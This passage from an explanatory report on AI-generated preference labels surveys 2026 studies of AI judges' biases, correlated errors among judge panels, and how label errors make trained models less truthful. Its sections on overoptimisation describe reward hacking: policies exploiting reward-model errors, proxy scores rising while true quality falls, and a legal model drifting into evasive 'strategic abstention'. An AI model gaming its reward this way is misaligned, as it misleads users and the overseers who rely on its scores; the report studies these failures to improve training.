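A positive reward means that people would rather accept the answer than reject all the candidates. If every candidate's reward is negative, none is good enough. In their experiments, Rho and Lee generated answers in small batches until one passed a threshold, and gave no answer if none did. This method accepted 70% fewer unacceptable answers.

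### Preference scores and real users

People using an assistant normally see one answer at a time, so their reactions are closer to a satisfaction label than to a comparison. *UXBench* (Hong, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) collected such reactions from users of a large Chinese AI assistant. Verbosity was the most common fault in the answers they disliked. Added detail, which helped the Tencent model win comparisons, can evidently put off someone who sees only one answer.

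The researchers then asked 26 language models to predict whether users had liked or disliked each of 2,000 answers, half of them liked. The most accurate, Claude Opus 4.7, recognised 89.1% of the liked answers but only 61.5% of the disliked ones, and every other model also missed more disliked answers than liked ones. Finer scales did not help three leading models, which recognised 56% to 65% of disliked answers with a yes-or-no verdict and 43% to 59% with scales of four to seven points.

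*Language Models Don't Know What You Want* (2026) describes a similar failure with personalised research reports. Four AI judges predicted users' satisfaction with them no better than a rule that always guessed the more common reaction.

Preference and satisfaction usually agree when one answer clearly fails. Hong and colleagues trained a judge model on about 17,000 user reactions, then took 30 pairs of answers in which it had marked one good and the other bad. Human annotators, who could not see these marks, preferred the good answer 83.3% of the time. But this selection left out pairs in which both answers were good or both were bad, where people can prefer one answer without it being any more satisfactory. The user reactions are also limited evidence, since people clicked "dislike" only 65 times in 40,000 sampled conversations, and those who click may not be typical.

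Users' satisfaction with a whole product is even harder to connect to the quality of its answers. In *Beyond Benchmarks*, Awan, Munaf and Noor (2026) found no statistically significant difference in users' satisfaction with Claude, ChatGPT and DeepSeek, although the three had different benchmark results. But the researchers recruited mainly through online technology forums, and respondents were also judging things such as price and interface.

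Sometimes preference and user behaviour improve together. *SkillChain* (2026) describes an update to a shopping assistant that answers questions about images. In a blind comparison, annotators preferred the new answers. In a live trial with about 80,000 daily users, the share of answers that people read in full rose by 5 percentage points, and the share of users who returned within the week rose by 1.2 points. These results are encouraging, but a user may read a wrong answer in full and return without noticing the mistake.

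## Which judgements AI labellers get wrong

To check their AI labels, Li and colleagues sampled 500 pairs of answers from each main category of prompt and had human evaluators compare them. Excluding ties, gpt-3.5-turbo's labels matched the evaluators' preferences on 78.05% of open questions, 55.55% of mathematics problems and 48.13% of multiple-choice questions. They matched on 56.60% of a mixed group of reasoning, reading comprehension and summary tasks, and on 58.60% of the whole sample.

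Random guessing would give 50%, with a standard error of about 2.2 points for 500 pairs, or a little more if ties are excluded. The multiple-choice labels were therefore no better than chance, and the mathematics labels were only slightly better. The labels on open questions were about as good as could be expected, given that OpenAI's contractors agreed with each other about 73% of the time.

The labeller tended to give higher scores to detailed and stylish answers, even when the task had a right answer. This tendency produces many good labels on open questions, where people often prefer the fuller answer too, but detail and style have no bearing on which option is right in a multiple-choice question. The 48% figure only partly measures how well the labeller spots the right option, because sometimes both answers choose it or both miss it, and the preference then depends on the explanation.

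### Unable to solve the problem, or failing to check it

Li and colleagues suggest that the labels were poor because gpt-3.5-turbo could not solve every problem itself and because it did not follow the procedure they expected. That procedure was to work out the correct answer, compare both responses with it and only then give scores. A labeller that doesn't follow it can give poor labels even on a problem it could solve. The audit can't separate the two explanations. Agreement on mathematics and multiple choice rose to at least 80% when the team supplied correct answers, but supplying them would help in either case.

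Most later evidence comes from AI judges, which compare answers as labellers do, but for evaluation. Lukassen, Weisser and Silbersdorff (2026), in *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?*, tested GPT-3.5 Turbo and six newer judges, using material from an earlier benchmark called CALM. One test used pairs of answers that both reached the right result, but put a flawed argument in the better one. After adjustment for chance, GPT-3.5 Turbo overlooked the flaw in 35% of cases and GPT-4o in 1%. The judge only had to follow the argument, not find the solution, so this looks more like a failure to check.

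In *Opening LLM Judges*, Mukherjee and Sitaram (2026) trained small classifiers, called probes, to predict human preferences from a judge's internal activations, the numbers it computes while reading the answers. They tested 50 open-weight judges on the adversarial part of the LLMBar benchmark, where the better-looking answer is deliberately the worse one. The judges' verdicts matched the human labels only 45.6% of the time, while the probes' predictions matched 84.6% of the time.

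Length may explain some of the probes' success, since always choosing the shorter answer would score 79.9% on this set. After the researchers removed the influence of length and eight other surface features, the probes still scored 68.6%, against 50.7% for probes trained on shuffled labels. So the models contained some information about which answer people would prefer, but their verdicts did not reflect it.

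That advantage disappeared on JudgeBench, a set of hard problems that pairs a correct answer with a plausible wrong one from the same model. The judges' verdicts were right 54.5% of the time and the probes 54.8%. A simple probe can miss information that a model holds in a more complicated form, but this result gives no reason to think that the judges encoded which answers were right and failed to use that information. It is more likely that these models could not solve the problems.

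### Measuring a bias

AI labellers also respond to features that should not affect the verdict. To measure such a bias, researchers change one feature and count how many verdicts change. Some verdicts change even when a judge receives exactly the same prompt twice, so Lukassen and colleagues subtract those:

excess = share of verdicts that change with the feature − share that change on repetition

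The table gives the excess per 100 verdicts. For flawed reasoning, it gives the number of flaws overlooked. The 2026 judges are Claude Haiku 5.5, Claude Sonnet 5.5, Gemini 3.8 Flash, Qwen3.8-27B and GPT-6.1 Sol.

| Change to the prompt | GPT-3.5 Turbo | GPT-4o | Five 2026 judges |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answers swap places | 37 | 21 | 1–6 |
| Flawed reasoning in the better answer | 35 | 1 | 2–10 |
| Padding in the worse answer | 16 | 2 | 0–3 |
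| Padding in the better answer | 7 | 4 | 10–19 |
| Claim that most people prefer the worse answer | 15 | 3 | 1–6 |
| Invented citation in the worse answer | 13 | 12 | 9–32 |
| Invented citation in the better answer | 7 | 14 | 26–35 |
| Emotional tone in either answer | 17 | 30 | 29–38 |

### Position

GPT-3.5 Turbo favoured whichever answer came first, although the prompt told it to ignore the order. The 2026 judges had almost lost this habit.

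Li and colleagues averaged the scores from both answer orders, so a simple preference for the first or second answer can't explain their chance-level labels. Across Mukherjee and Sitaram's eight benchmarks, averaging raised average agreement with the reference labels from 57.7% to 62.5%, but it leaves the judge's other biases intact. On LLMBar it lowered agreement from 48.3% to 45.6%, because the position effect had partly hidden the judges' preference for longer answers.

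The order of the answers affects an AI judge's verdict more when the question is hard for the judge. Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026), in *Reliability without Validity*, tested 21 judges in March and April 2026, 16 of them for consistency. On MT-Bench, a set of chat answers with human preferences, the median judge changed 9% of its verdicts when the answers swapped places. On JudgeBench, which is harder, it changed 17%. Repeating the comparison in the same order won't reveal this bias. Qwen 3 8B gave nearly identical verdicts on repeated runs, yet it chose the answer in one position 69% of the time.

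### Length and detail

When Lukassen and colleagues padded the worse answer, GPT-3.5 Turbo's accuracy fell from 86% to 72%, while the median 2026 judge stayed at 97% or 98%. Padding the better answer raised GPT-3.5 Turbo's accuracy to 95% and lowered the median 2026 judge's to 85%. The newer judges evidently penalise padding. That may be reasonable, since padding makes a good answer worse and could reverse a close comparison.

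At Tencent, the instructions themselves asked the labeller to consider the "level of details". Part of its taste for detail was therefore compliance.

Norman and colleagues instead measured length bias as the correlation between the difference in length and the verdict, and found almost none in any of their 21 judges. This is weaker evidence than the padding test because a correlation mixes bias with any real link between length and quality, and the researchers warn against generalising beyond their single prompt.

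Removing a length bias does not by itself produce better labels. Mukherjee and Sitaram deleted the part of the judges' activations that carried information about length. Their measure of length bias went from 0.41 to −0.11, but agreement with human labels did not change. On LLMBar pairs balanced for length, the verdicts matched the human labels only 48.2% of the time.

### Confident tone and polish

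Tripathi and colleagues used rewrites to show that an AI judge may switch to an answer merely because it sounds more confident. Lukassen and colleagues tested two related features, citations and emotional tone, but not confidence by itself.

GPT-3.5 Turbo favoured answers with invented citations, while all six newer judges penalised them. When the better answer contained an invented citation, the accuracy of the median 2026 judge fell from 67% to 31%. The judges may be right to penalise invented sources, and only a test with real citations could show whether they penalise those too.

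Emotional tone had the largest effect. Rewriting the better answer to sound cheerful, sad, angry or fearful lowered the 2026 judges' median accuracy from 97% to 30%. But GPT-4-Turbo did the rewriting and may have made the answers less clear as well as more emotional. Both answers in each pair gave the right result, so the judges erred only about which one was better.

RM-Bench tests that more dangerous case. The worse answer in a pair can contain a small but decisive error and still look more polished, so a judge scores well only if it puts substance above style, as *Making Evaluation Explicit Is Not Enough* (2026) explains. *JudgeProfile* (Cao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested 21 judges on a selection of these pairs. Mistral-Small-24B, from 2025, was right only 29.7% of the time, far below chance. Gemma-4-31B, from 2026, reached 81.5%, so polish still appears to mislead some good judges.

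### Familiar text and a judge's own answers

Many studies report that AI judges favour their own answers. One proposed cause is familiarity, which researchers measure by perplexity, or how surprising a text is to the model. *Who Judges Matters* (2026) reviews this work, including evidence that judges favour models from their own family. Swapping the order of the answers or hiding which models wrote them does not help, because the familiar wording is still in the text.

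Self-preference is easy to overestimate. A model that gets a hard question wrong will probably also misjudge other answers to it, so it may choose its own answer even if it has no bias towards its own work. *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (2026) corrects for this by using models of similar ability as a baseline. The correction reduced measured self-preference by 99% on a set of mathematics problems, 79% on general instructions and 68% on questions about truthfulness. On the MMLU exam, seven of 11 models still showed a significant preference for their own answers.

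The cause may matter little for labelling, because the labeller still rewards answers that share its mistakes. In the Tencent study, some of the answers came from ChatGPT and GPT-4, and the starting model had been trained on GPT answers. The labeller, gpt-3.5-turbo, was therefore often judging text much like its own. Li and colleagues did not test whether this affected the labels.

### Seeing differently or weighing differently

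A labeller can disagree with people because it misperceives an answer or because it has different priorities. Cao and colleagues distinguished these causes by asking their 21 judges to compare about 50,000 pairs of answers on 87 attributes, such as clarity and correctness, and separately to choose the better answer overall.

When two judges chose different winners, they still agreed on 85.9% of the attribute comparisons. This figure excludes two judges with severe position bias. For example, 19 judges split 8 to 11 over which of two home workout plans was better, but all of them rated the same plan as more specific.

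A study with seven people gave a similar result. The human majority and the AI majority agreed on 54 of 55 attribute comparisons but on only 13 of 22 overall choices. In these cases, people and AI judges mostly saw the same qualities but weighed them differently. The researchers chose most of the cases because AI judges disagreed about them, so the figures don't show how often people and AI differ on ordinary pairs.

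When two judges chose different winners, they still agreed 91.5% of the time on which answer was more harmful, but only 66.0% of the time on which had the more correct result and 64.2% on which was more factually accurate. The evidence on truthfulness is mixed, because the judges agreed 89.2% of the time on which answer hallucinated more.

Cao and colleagues then kept each judge's attribute comparisons and learned new weights for them from reference labels. This raised average agreement with those labels from 66.5% to 72.0%. On JudgeBench, it improved some weaker judges but lowered the accuracy of several of the best ones. Qwen3.6-27B fell from 90.9% to 87.0%, and Gemma-4-26B from 89.6% to 75.3%. Some of the decline may come from overfitting, since there were only 463 training pairs for 87 weights. Still, reweighting can correct a preference for detail much more easily than an error about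 which answer is right.

### Nine judges, about two votes

Letting several AI labellers vote corrects individual mistakes well only if those mistakes are largely independent. Kohli (2026) tested this in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* with nine models from seven families, including GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. In the main test, each model read 1,000 pairs of sentences and decided whether the first implied the second, contradicted it or left it open. A hundred people had labelled each pair, and Kohli counted a model's answer as an error if it differed from the majority's.

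The number of independent votes that a panel of k judges is worth is

effective votes = k / (1 + (k − 1)φ)

where φ is the average correlation between two judges' errors. Here φ was 0.391, so nine judges were worth 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391), or about 2.2 votes. With that correlation, even an unlimited number of judges would be worth less than 2.6.

The nine judges' majority vote was right 72.0% of the time, and the best single judge was right 71.8% of the time. A majority vote of independent judges with the same individual error rates would have been right about 94% of the time, even allowing for some items being harder than others. All nine judges were wrong on 51 items. If their errors had been independent, the expected number would have been less than one. When all nine gave the same label, it was wrong 9% of the time.

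Kohli found similar results on two other reasoning sets, where the best single judge beat the panel. On RewardBench, where judges choose between two answers as in preference labelling, the nine judges were equivalent to about 2.0 independent votes. Giving more accurate judges more weight, or using other established methods of combining votes, closed at most 11% of the gap between the panel and independent voting.

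For the sentence pairs, the label treated as correct was the one most human annotators chose. People disagreed about many of the items, so some of the shared "errors" may be defensible readings. The human annotators were not fully independent either, though by the same measure they were worth 4.0 to 5.8 votes. A panel of AI models can reduce the effect of one model's quirks, but its unanimous labels deserve much less trust than agreement among nine independent labellers.

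### How accurate the best judges are now

AI judges were weak at recognising correct answers in 2024, but by early 2026 the best were very good at it on standard benchmarks. The next table shows results from Norman and colleagues, Cao and colleagues, and *Skill-RM* (2026), which introduces a judge that follows a packaged evaluation procedure.

| Judge | JudgeBench | RM-Bench | RewardBench 2 | Results from |
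|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 59.8% | 73.1% | 64.9% | *Skill-RM* |
| Skill-RM, using Qwen3.5-27B | 82.1% | 91.5% | 85.0% | *Skill-RM* |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 90.9% | 80.1% | 93.5% | Cao and colleagues |
| GPT-4o | 66.7% | – | – | Norman and colleagues |
| GPT-5.4 | 81.2% | – | – | Norman and colleagues |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 95.6% | – | – | Norman and colleagues |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 96.4% | – | – | Norman and colleagues |

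RewardBench 2 covers factuality, precise instructions, mathematics and safety, among other things. The studies used different selections and formats, so only figures from the same study are directly comparable.

The two highest scores may be slightly inflated. Norman and colleagues also report agreement corrected for chance, and for both models it is lower than these percentages imply, most likely because the percentages leave out a few pairs that the model called a tie. Counting those pairs as errors would put both models at about 92% to 94%. However, several models, including GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, might have scored higher if the researchers had not switched off their built-in reasoning.

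Agreement with human preferences would not have revealed this progress. On MT-Bench, all 21 judges matched people's choices 79% to 85% of the time. Llama 3.3 70B ranked fifth on that benchmark after correction for chance, but it was right only 66% of the time on JudgeBench, which placed it near the bottom. A developer who tests a labeller only against human preferences could therefore choose one that often misses wrong answers.

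Cheap labellers can still be as inaccurate as those of 2024. *VERA* (October 2026) reported JudgeBench scores of 57% and 62% for judges with 8 and 14 billion parameters, even after special training. Size alone doesn't determine accuracy, since Qwen3.5-4B reached 81% in tests by Cao and colleagues. But a team that picks a small model to save money can't assume it is as accurate as the best ones.

### What remains difficult

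Stronger labellers have largely overcome their position bias, their preference for padded answers and their failure to notice flawed reasoning. They can also solve far more of the problems they judge. But several other kinds of judgement remain unreliable.

One judgement AI labellers often get wrong is whether an answer follows its instructions. On IF-RewardBench, a 2026 benchmark for this skill, Cao and colleagues found that Gemma-4-31B was right 69% of the time and Qwen3.6-27B 65%. The same two models scored about 94% on RewardBench 2. These errors matter for labelling because a correct answer can still break a rule the user set, as the Tencent model's did when it added explanations to its code.

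AI labellers also struggle with ambiguous cases. In *How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?* (2026), recent LLM judges classified the accuracy of answers correctly about 96% of the time overall, but only 60% to 70% of the time on ambiguous items. Those items accounted for about four-fifths of the errors, and changing the prompt or the amount of reasoning made little difference.

Where people's preferences differ, there may be no single right label. Galatolo and Beloucif (2026), in *Low-Resource Preference Adaptation of LLMs via Activation-Based Label Propagation*, used models with up to 14 billion parameters as labellers. None clearly beat chance on HH-RLHF, a set of human preferences on which annotators agree only about 63% of the time. Larger judges in tests by Cao and colleagues reached 60% to 64%, so they may already be near the limit set by human disagreement.

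Galatolo and Beloucif also examined preferences from people in many countries. The models' activations differed clearly between preferred and rejected answers before preference training, but much less or not at all afterwards. They conclude that preference-trained models would be poor labellers for groups outside the mainstream. That is plausible, but the evidence comes from activations rather than from labels the models gave for those groups.

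Evidence from expert fields is limited. Cao and colleagues compared AI labellers' choices with users' votes on expert-level and general prompts from the website behind Chatbot Arena. Gemma-4-31B agreed with 66.4% of the votes on expert prompts and 65.4% on general ones, while DeepSeek-V4-Pro agreed with 61.9% and 63.8%. By this measure, the expert prompts were not noticeably harder. But the votes record users' preferences, and users may not have known which answers were correct. In medicine or law, an AI labeller could match such votes and still miss an error that only a specialist would notice.

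## How labelling errors turn into wrong and untruthful answers

An AI labeller can get four in ten labels wrong and still produce a useful reward model if its errors are random. But consistent errors, such as a preference for detail, carry over through training into the policy's answers.

### Random and systematic errors

Suppose that answer A deserves d points more reward than answer B, and that a fixed share ε of all labels flip at random. The chance that a label favours A is then

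P(label favours A) = ε + (1 − 2ε) × σ(d)

While the error rate ε is below one half, the better answer still wins most of its labels, so with enough labels the reward model ranks the answers correctly. The errors narrow the gaps between scores. With ε = 0.2, an answer with a two-point lead wins 73% of its labels, compared with 88% without errors, and the reward model gives it a lead of about one point. For the same β, the policy then moves in the right direction but less far. At ε = 0.5 the labels are random, so the reward model can't learn from them which answer is better.

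Developers who know ε can even correct for it. The textbook *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives a version of the DPO loss that subtracts the expected effect of the flips:

corrected loss = ((1 − ε) × loss with the label as given − ε × loss with the label reversed) / (1 − 2ε)

Experiments confirm that reward models tolerate a good deal of random error. In *Beyond Binary Preferences* (2026), a reward model trained with 25% random labels scored 80.4% on RewardBench, close to the result with clean labels. One trained entirely on random labels scored 53.2%, where chance is 50%. In *Aligning to Illusions*, Wu (2026) flipped 10% of the labels in HH-RLHF, and accuracy fell by only 0.9 points.

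Accuracy doesn't capture all of the damage, though. In Wu's experiment, the average gap between the scores of preferred and rejected answers halved when about 16% of labels were wrong for a small reward model, and 33% for a larger one. The reward models also relied more on answer length as the labels became less informative. The correlation between length and reward was 0.16 with clean labels. With half the labels flipped, which made them pure noise, the scores still weren't random and the correlation was 0.39, although Wu used different kinds of correlation for the two figures.

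Real errors are also spread unevenly. At Tencent, the labels were much less reliable on multiple-choice questions than on open ones. *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* (2026) estimates that 39% of the human labels in HH-RLHF are noisy and argues that such noise is concentrated on complex or ambiguous prompts. Wu tested how much the placement of errors matters by flipping 30% of labels. When the flipped labels were on the clearest pairs, the small reward model reversed its preference on 23% of pairs. When they were on the closest pairs, it reversed its preference on 40%, almost as many as when Wu flipped half of all labels at random.

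Errors that consistently favour one kind of answer are even more harmful, because extra data makes the reward model fit them more exactly. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) makes this argument about human raters whose condition affects their judgement, and it applies equally to an AI labeller. A bias too slight to notice in the labels can be obvious in the trained model. In the paper's example, a bias moves the preference between two answers from 50% to 53%, which is a reward difference of only 0.12 under the Bradley-Terry formula. With β at 0.1, the ideal policy multiplies the favoured answer's odds by exp(1.2), or 3.3.

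The Tencent errors were clearly of this consistent kind. The reward model predicted 85% of gpt-3.5-turbo's held-out labels, although gpt-3.5-turbo's labels matched people's preferences only 58.6% of the time. If gpt-3.5-turbo had differed from people only through random flips, no reward model could have predicted much more than 58.6% of its labels. People are inconsistent too, but if they agreed with each other as often as OpenAI's contractors did (73%), that would raise the ceiling only to about 63%. Most of the disagreement must therefore have followed rules that the reward model could learn from the text. The 85% and 58.6% figures come from different samples, and the 58.6% leaves out ties, but these differences are unlikely to explain such a wide gap.

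A developer can easily mistake held-out accuracy for a measure of label quality. When Li and colleagues improved their labels, agreement with people rose by almost ten points, to 68.35%, while held-out accuracy rose only from 85.03% to 85.72%. Very large errors can escape notice in the same way. Wu recounts that UltraFeedback, a widely used set of AI preference labels, had a scoring bug that nobody found until someone inspected the data by hand, months after its release. Correcting the bug changed the preferred answer in nearly half of the examples.

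### A reward for detail

A small example shows how a consistent error can make a model less correct while people prefer its answers. Suppose the starting model gives four kinds of answer to a prompt, and the reward model gives one point for detail and nothing for correctness. With β = 1, the ideal policy multiplies the probability of each detailed answer by exp(1), or 2.72, and leaves the probabilities of the plain answers unchanged. Dividing the results by their total, 1.378, gives the new probabilities.

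| Answer | Starting model | Reward | Probability × exp(reward) | Trained model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct and plain | 0.53 | 0 | 0.530 | 0.385 |
| Correct and detailed | 0.10 | 1 | 0.272 | 0.197 |
| Wrong and plain | 0.25 | 0 | 0.250 | 0.181 |
| Wrong and detailed | 0.12 | 1 | 0.326 | 0.237 |

The share of correct answers falls from 63% to 58%. Suppose that a person compares one answer from each model, always chooses a correct answer over a wrong one, however detailed the wrong one is, and considers detail only when the two are equally correct. The trained model wins 38% of these comparisons, ties 30% and loses 32%, so its win rate is 53%, counting ties as half. It loses more often than it wins when only one answer is correct, but its win rate is 60% when both are correct or both are wrong, which happens in just over half of all cases.

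The fall in correctness depends on the assumption that detailed answers were wrong more often before training. In the starting model, 45% of detailed answers are correct, compared with 68% of plain ones. If the two percentages had been equal, training would have left correctness unchanged. If detailed answers had been correct more often, as they may be when writing out the steps helps to solve a problem, the same faulty reward would have improved correctness.

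Monteiro Paes, Mackraz and colleagues (2026), in *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment*, prove the general rule. For any quality that one can score in an answer, the ideal policy changes its average by

change = Cov(quality, exp(r/β)) / average of exp(r/β)

where the covariance and the average are over the starting model's answers. A quality improves if the answers with high rewards already tended to have it, and declines if they tended to lack it. Developers can estimate this before training by sampling answers from the starting model and scoring them for both reward and correctness. The estimate is for the ideal policy, however. In the same paper's experiments, common training algorithms gained much less reward than the ideal policy would for the same KL divergence.

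In this example, even a slight preference for correct answers would have prevented the harm. If a correct answer earned an extra 0.2 points, a fifth of the reward for detail, the share of correct answers would stay at 63%. The reward model would learn a bonus of that size from a labeller who chose the correct one of two equally detailed answers 55% of the time. So this mechanism does damage only when the labels barely depend on correctness, as seems to have been the case with gpt-3.5-turbo's labels on multiple-choice questions.

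### What further training does

A weaker KL penalty moves the policy further in the same direction. With β = 0.5, correct answers in the example fall to 53% and the win rate rises to 56%. With β = 0.1, the policy gives almost only detailed answers, of which 45% are correct, and wins 60% of its comparisons. People's preference for the model keeps growing in this example because the policy only chooses among four kinds of answer whose quality is fixed. A real policy can also drift towards unusual answers that the reward model misjudges badly, and people may then also like it less.

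This is called overoptimisation. Studying it requires a measure of real quality that is practical to apply throughout training, so researchers usually use a large "gold" reward model in place of people. The gold model labels pairs of answers, a smaller proxy reward model learns from those labels, and the policy trains against the proxy while the gold model scores its answers. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) summarises the best-known results, by Gao and colleagues. The proxy score keeps rising while the gold score levels off and then falls, and the gap between them grows predictably with the amount of optimisation. Retraining the reward model on new human feedback slows this down, but each round helps less than the one before.

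Monteiro Paes and colleagues explain why the gap can open so quickly. If the reward model overrates an answer by e points, the ideal policy multiplies that answer's odds by an extra exp(e/β). For example, the starting model might give a bad answer once in 10,000 attempts, and the reward model might overrate it by one point when all other answers have equal rewards. The ideal policy would then give the bad answer about three times in 10,000 with β = 1, but 69% of the time with β = 0.1.

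A common remedy is to average the scores of several reward models. Monteiro Paes and colleagues prove that this removes errors that differ between models but not errors they share. Reward models that learn from one AI labeller will share its biases, and Kohli's findings on nine judges suggest that using several labellers would help less than it appears to.

More labels of the same kind also bring diminishing returns. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) repeated the gold-and-proxy set-up with proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters and between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. The results fitted a curve based on the square root of log M, where M is the number of comparisons, both with and without label noise. Going from 600 to 300,000 comparisons, a 500-fold increase, raises the square root of log M by only 40%.

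A rising reward does not show which of these things is happening. Wu generated 64 answers to each of 200 prompts and had reward models trained on increasingly corrupted labels choose the best. The reward model trained with half its labels flipped gave its choices steadily higher scores as it had more answers to choose from, but the uncorrupted reward model scored those choices no higher than random ones.

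Recent work finds the same divergence when the reward is a rubric, or checklist of criteria, instead of a score learned from preference labels. In *Rubric Dropout* (2026), a model trained on medical questions improved on a separate set of hard health questions until about step 240, when its true score peaked at 31.2%. By step 600, the true score had fallen to about 28%, while the proxy score had risen to 72%. With science questions, the true score fell 22 points from its peak.

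Stopping early does not help when the reward is wrong about ordinary answers from the start. *Better Call Reward* (2026) describes a legal model whose answers became 86 words longer after training, with more citations and much more legal phrasing, but were less accurate. On 320 held-out questions, 141 answers went from right to wrong and four went from wrong to right, so accuracy fell by 43 percentage points. On a smaller test of 84 questions, accuracy had already fallen from 50% at step 15 to 33% at step 45, less than a tenth of the way through training. The KL divergence was still below 0.01, so a KL penalty would hardly have affected training at that point. The paper calls the behaviour strategic abstention, so many of the newly wrong answers may have avoided the question in legal language instead of stating something false.

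The Tencent results look more like the legal case than the medical one, because satisfaction was below its starting level at all three checkpoints. But the early drop amounted to a single answer, and the checkpoints would have missed any brief improvement between them.

### More detail, more false statements

Choosing among existing answers is only part of what training does. It can also lengthen the answers themselves, and that threatens truthfulness even if the model knows as much as before. If each claim has a 2% chance of being false, independently of the others, the chance that an answer with n claims contains at least one error is

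1 − 0.98ⁿ

The chance of at least one false claim is 10% for an answer with five claims and 33% for one with 20, even though 98% of claims are true in both cases. An evaluator who rejects any answer with a false statement, as the Tencent evaluators did with the answer about the poem, will therefore reject more than three times as many of the longer answers.

Li and colleagues concluded that this had happened to their model, which made more reasoning errors and false statements as its answers became more detailed. They expected using GPT-4 as the labeller to only partly solve the problem, because neither an AI labeller nor a reward model trained on its labels can check every detail of an answer.

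When Lin and colleagues trained a model on its own preference labels, 70% of the net additional claims in its biographies were false, compared with 56% of the claims before training. On their other two sets of factual prompts, false claims per answer also rose, from 29.0 to 34.6 and from 25.8 to 26.8. But the additional claims there were more accurate than the existing ones, so extra detail does not always come from topics where a model is less reliable.

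AI labels were only one cause of the false claims. Before any preference training, Lin and colleagues fine-tuned the model on answers written by people, and false claims per biography roughly doubled, from 13.5 to 26.8. Llama 2 Chat, which Meta had trained on human preferences, averaged 43.6.

Chaduvula, Radwan and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing Hallucinations in LLMs via Factuality-Aware Preference Learning*, tested seven newer open-weight models on preference labels from both people and AI models. They also tried a corrected version of DPO that reverses a label when the preferred answer contains false statements and the rejected one doesn't, and gives extra weight to pairs in which only one answer is factual. As an example of a label to reverse, they give one that ranks a confident, elaborate statement that Sydney is Australia's capital above the single word "Canberra". The table shows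 the share of answers that GPT-4o-mini scored below 5 out of 10 for factuality.

| Model | Before DPO | After ordinary DPO | After corrected DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-14B | 7.2% | 8.0% | 0.8% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 7.2% | 9.2% | 6.8% |
| Gemma-2-2B | 9.8% | 14.2% | 11.6% |
| Qwen2-7B | 18.2% | 23.8% | 8.2% |
| Llama-3-8B | 25.8% | 29.0% | 15.4% |
| Qwen3-8B | 42.4% | 30.2% | 8.4% |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 43.2% | 40.0% | 30.0% |

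Ordinary DPO made the five most factual models worse and the two least factual ones better. The smallest increases could be due to chance, but the pattern suggests that general preference labels can help a model that makes many errors and harm one that makes few. The gains from corrected DPO are harder to interpret, because GPT-4o-mini also supplied the factuality labels for training. A model could have improved partly by learning what GPT-4o-mini labels as factual.

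The model whose answers are preferred can be the less factual one, as *Learning to Reason for Factuality* (Chen, Kulikov and colleagues at Meta, 2025) shows. QwQ-32B, a model trained to reason at length, won 68% of comparisons with the non-reasoning Qwen 2.5 32B, judged by GPT-4o. But an automatic checker could support only 38.3% of its claims, against 51.4% of Qwen's, and by a rough calculation its answers contained about twice as many unsupported claims. The two models differ in much more than preference labels, so this comparison can't show what AI feedback contributed. When the team instead trained an 8-billion-parameter model with DPO purely for factual accuracy, the share of supported claims rose from 45.0% to 67.8%, but the model won only 37.8% of comparisons with its original version.

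Training directly against a score for factual accuracy also had side effects. When asked who Leon Wildes was, one early version answered that he was an immigration attorney and then listed many true facts about immigration law. Adding a reward for the number of true claims increased this padding and cut the win rate to 36.9%. The team got good results on both measures by rewarding the share of supported claims and adding a small bonus when an AI judge preferred the answer to the original model's, which brought supported claims to 68.1% and the win rate to 54.4%. The AI judge's preference was evidently useful for keeping answers relevant when a separate score measured accuracy.

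### When the labels are right

Even labels that always favour the more truthful answer can teach a model to say false things. In a smaller experiment, Lin and colleagues used Llama 2 7B to generate biographies with and without a search tool. With the tool, 55.4% of the facts were correct, compared with 39.1% without it. They then trained the model with DPO, using the more accurate biographies as preferred answers and the others as rejected ones. The model's share of correct facts fell to 23.5%, and its false claims rose to 34.9 per biography.

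The likely reason is that the preferred biographies contained facts the model hadn't learned. Training on thousands of obscure facts about 500 people could not teach it the facts about other people, but it could teach it to state such details anyway. When the researchers used a fact-checker to choose both the preferred and the rejected biographies from the model's own output, the share of correct facts rose slightly, to 41.6%.

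Accurate labels can also teach a model an unintended preference about style. *Style-Debiased DPO* (2026) trained three models to update their factual knowledge, using pairs in which the preferred answer had the right facts. On one dataset, the rejected answer was longer in at least 98% of pairs, and was on average between two and three and a half times as long as the preferred one. Ordinary DPO left all three models less accurate than they would have been without it. A version that separated differences in fact from differences in style made all three more accurate. The length difference at Tencent was in the opposite direction, but in both cases two features occurred together and the labels didn't show the reward model or policy which one had earned the preference.

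### Rewards for guessing

A model that doesn't know an answer can say so or guess. Suppose that a correct answer earns one point and anything else earns nothing. If the model's guess has a probability p of being right, guessing earns p points on average and admitting ignorance earns zero, so guessing is never worse. If a wrong answer costs k points, guessing pays only when

p > k / (1 + k)

A penalty of one point sets the threshold at 50%, and a penalty of three points sets it at 75%.

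Preference labels also give models an incentive to guess. A labeller who can check the facts will prefer a guess to "I don't know" when the guess is right, so a model gains by guessing when it is more likely right than wrong. If the labeller can't check the facts and likes specific, confident answers, they will prefer the guess nearly every time.

Some training data contains this incentive by design. *Know When You're Wrong* (2026) trained Qwen3-4B with DPO on several tasks. For trivia questions and school mathematics, the preferred answer was the correct one and the rejected answer was an empty string. A model trained on these pairs learns that answering is better than not answering, but not that a wrong answer is bad. The model's confidence became a less reliable guide to whether it was right after both DPO and reinforcement learning, but not after supervised fine-tuning on the same data.

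In *Revealing Behavioral Plasticity in Large Language Models*, Mao, Yu and colleagues (2026) at Alibaba combined the one-or-zero reward on factual questions with a method that steered the model towards answering directly. This raised accuracy on the SimpleQA benchmark from 18.9% to 28.3%, but accuracy doesn't measure whether the model also made more wrong guesses on questions it would previously have declined to answer.

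In *The Alignment Paradox*, Huang, Li and colleagues (2026) measured this more directly by counting confident answers, those in which the model gave its chosen words an average probability of at least 95%. They tested Tülu 3, an open model whose developers published a version from every stage of training, on 22,267 factual questions.

| After this stage | Confident and right | Confident and wrong | Wrong share of confident answers |
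|---|---|---|---|
| Pre-training | 6.49% | 0.28% (63 answers) | 4% |
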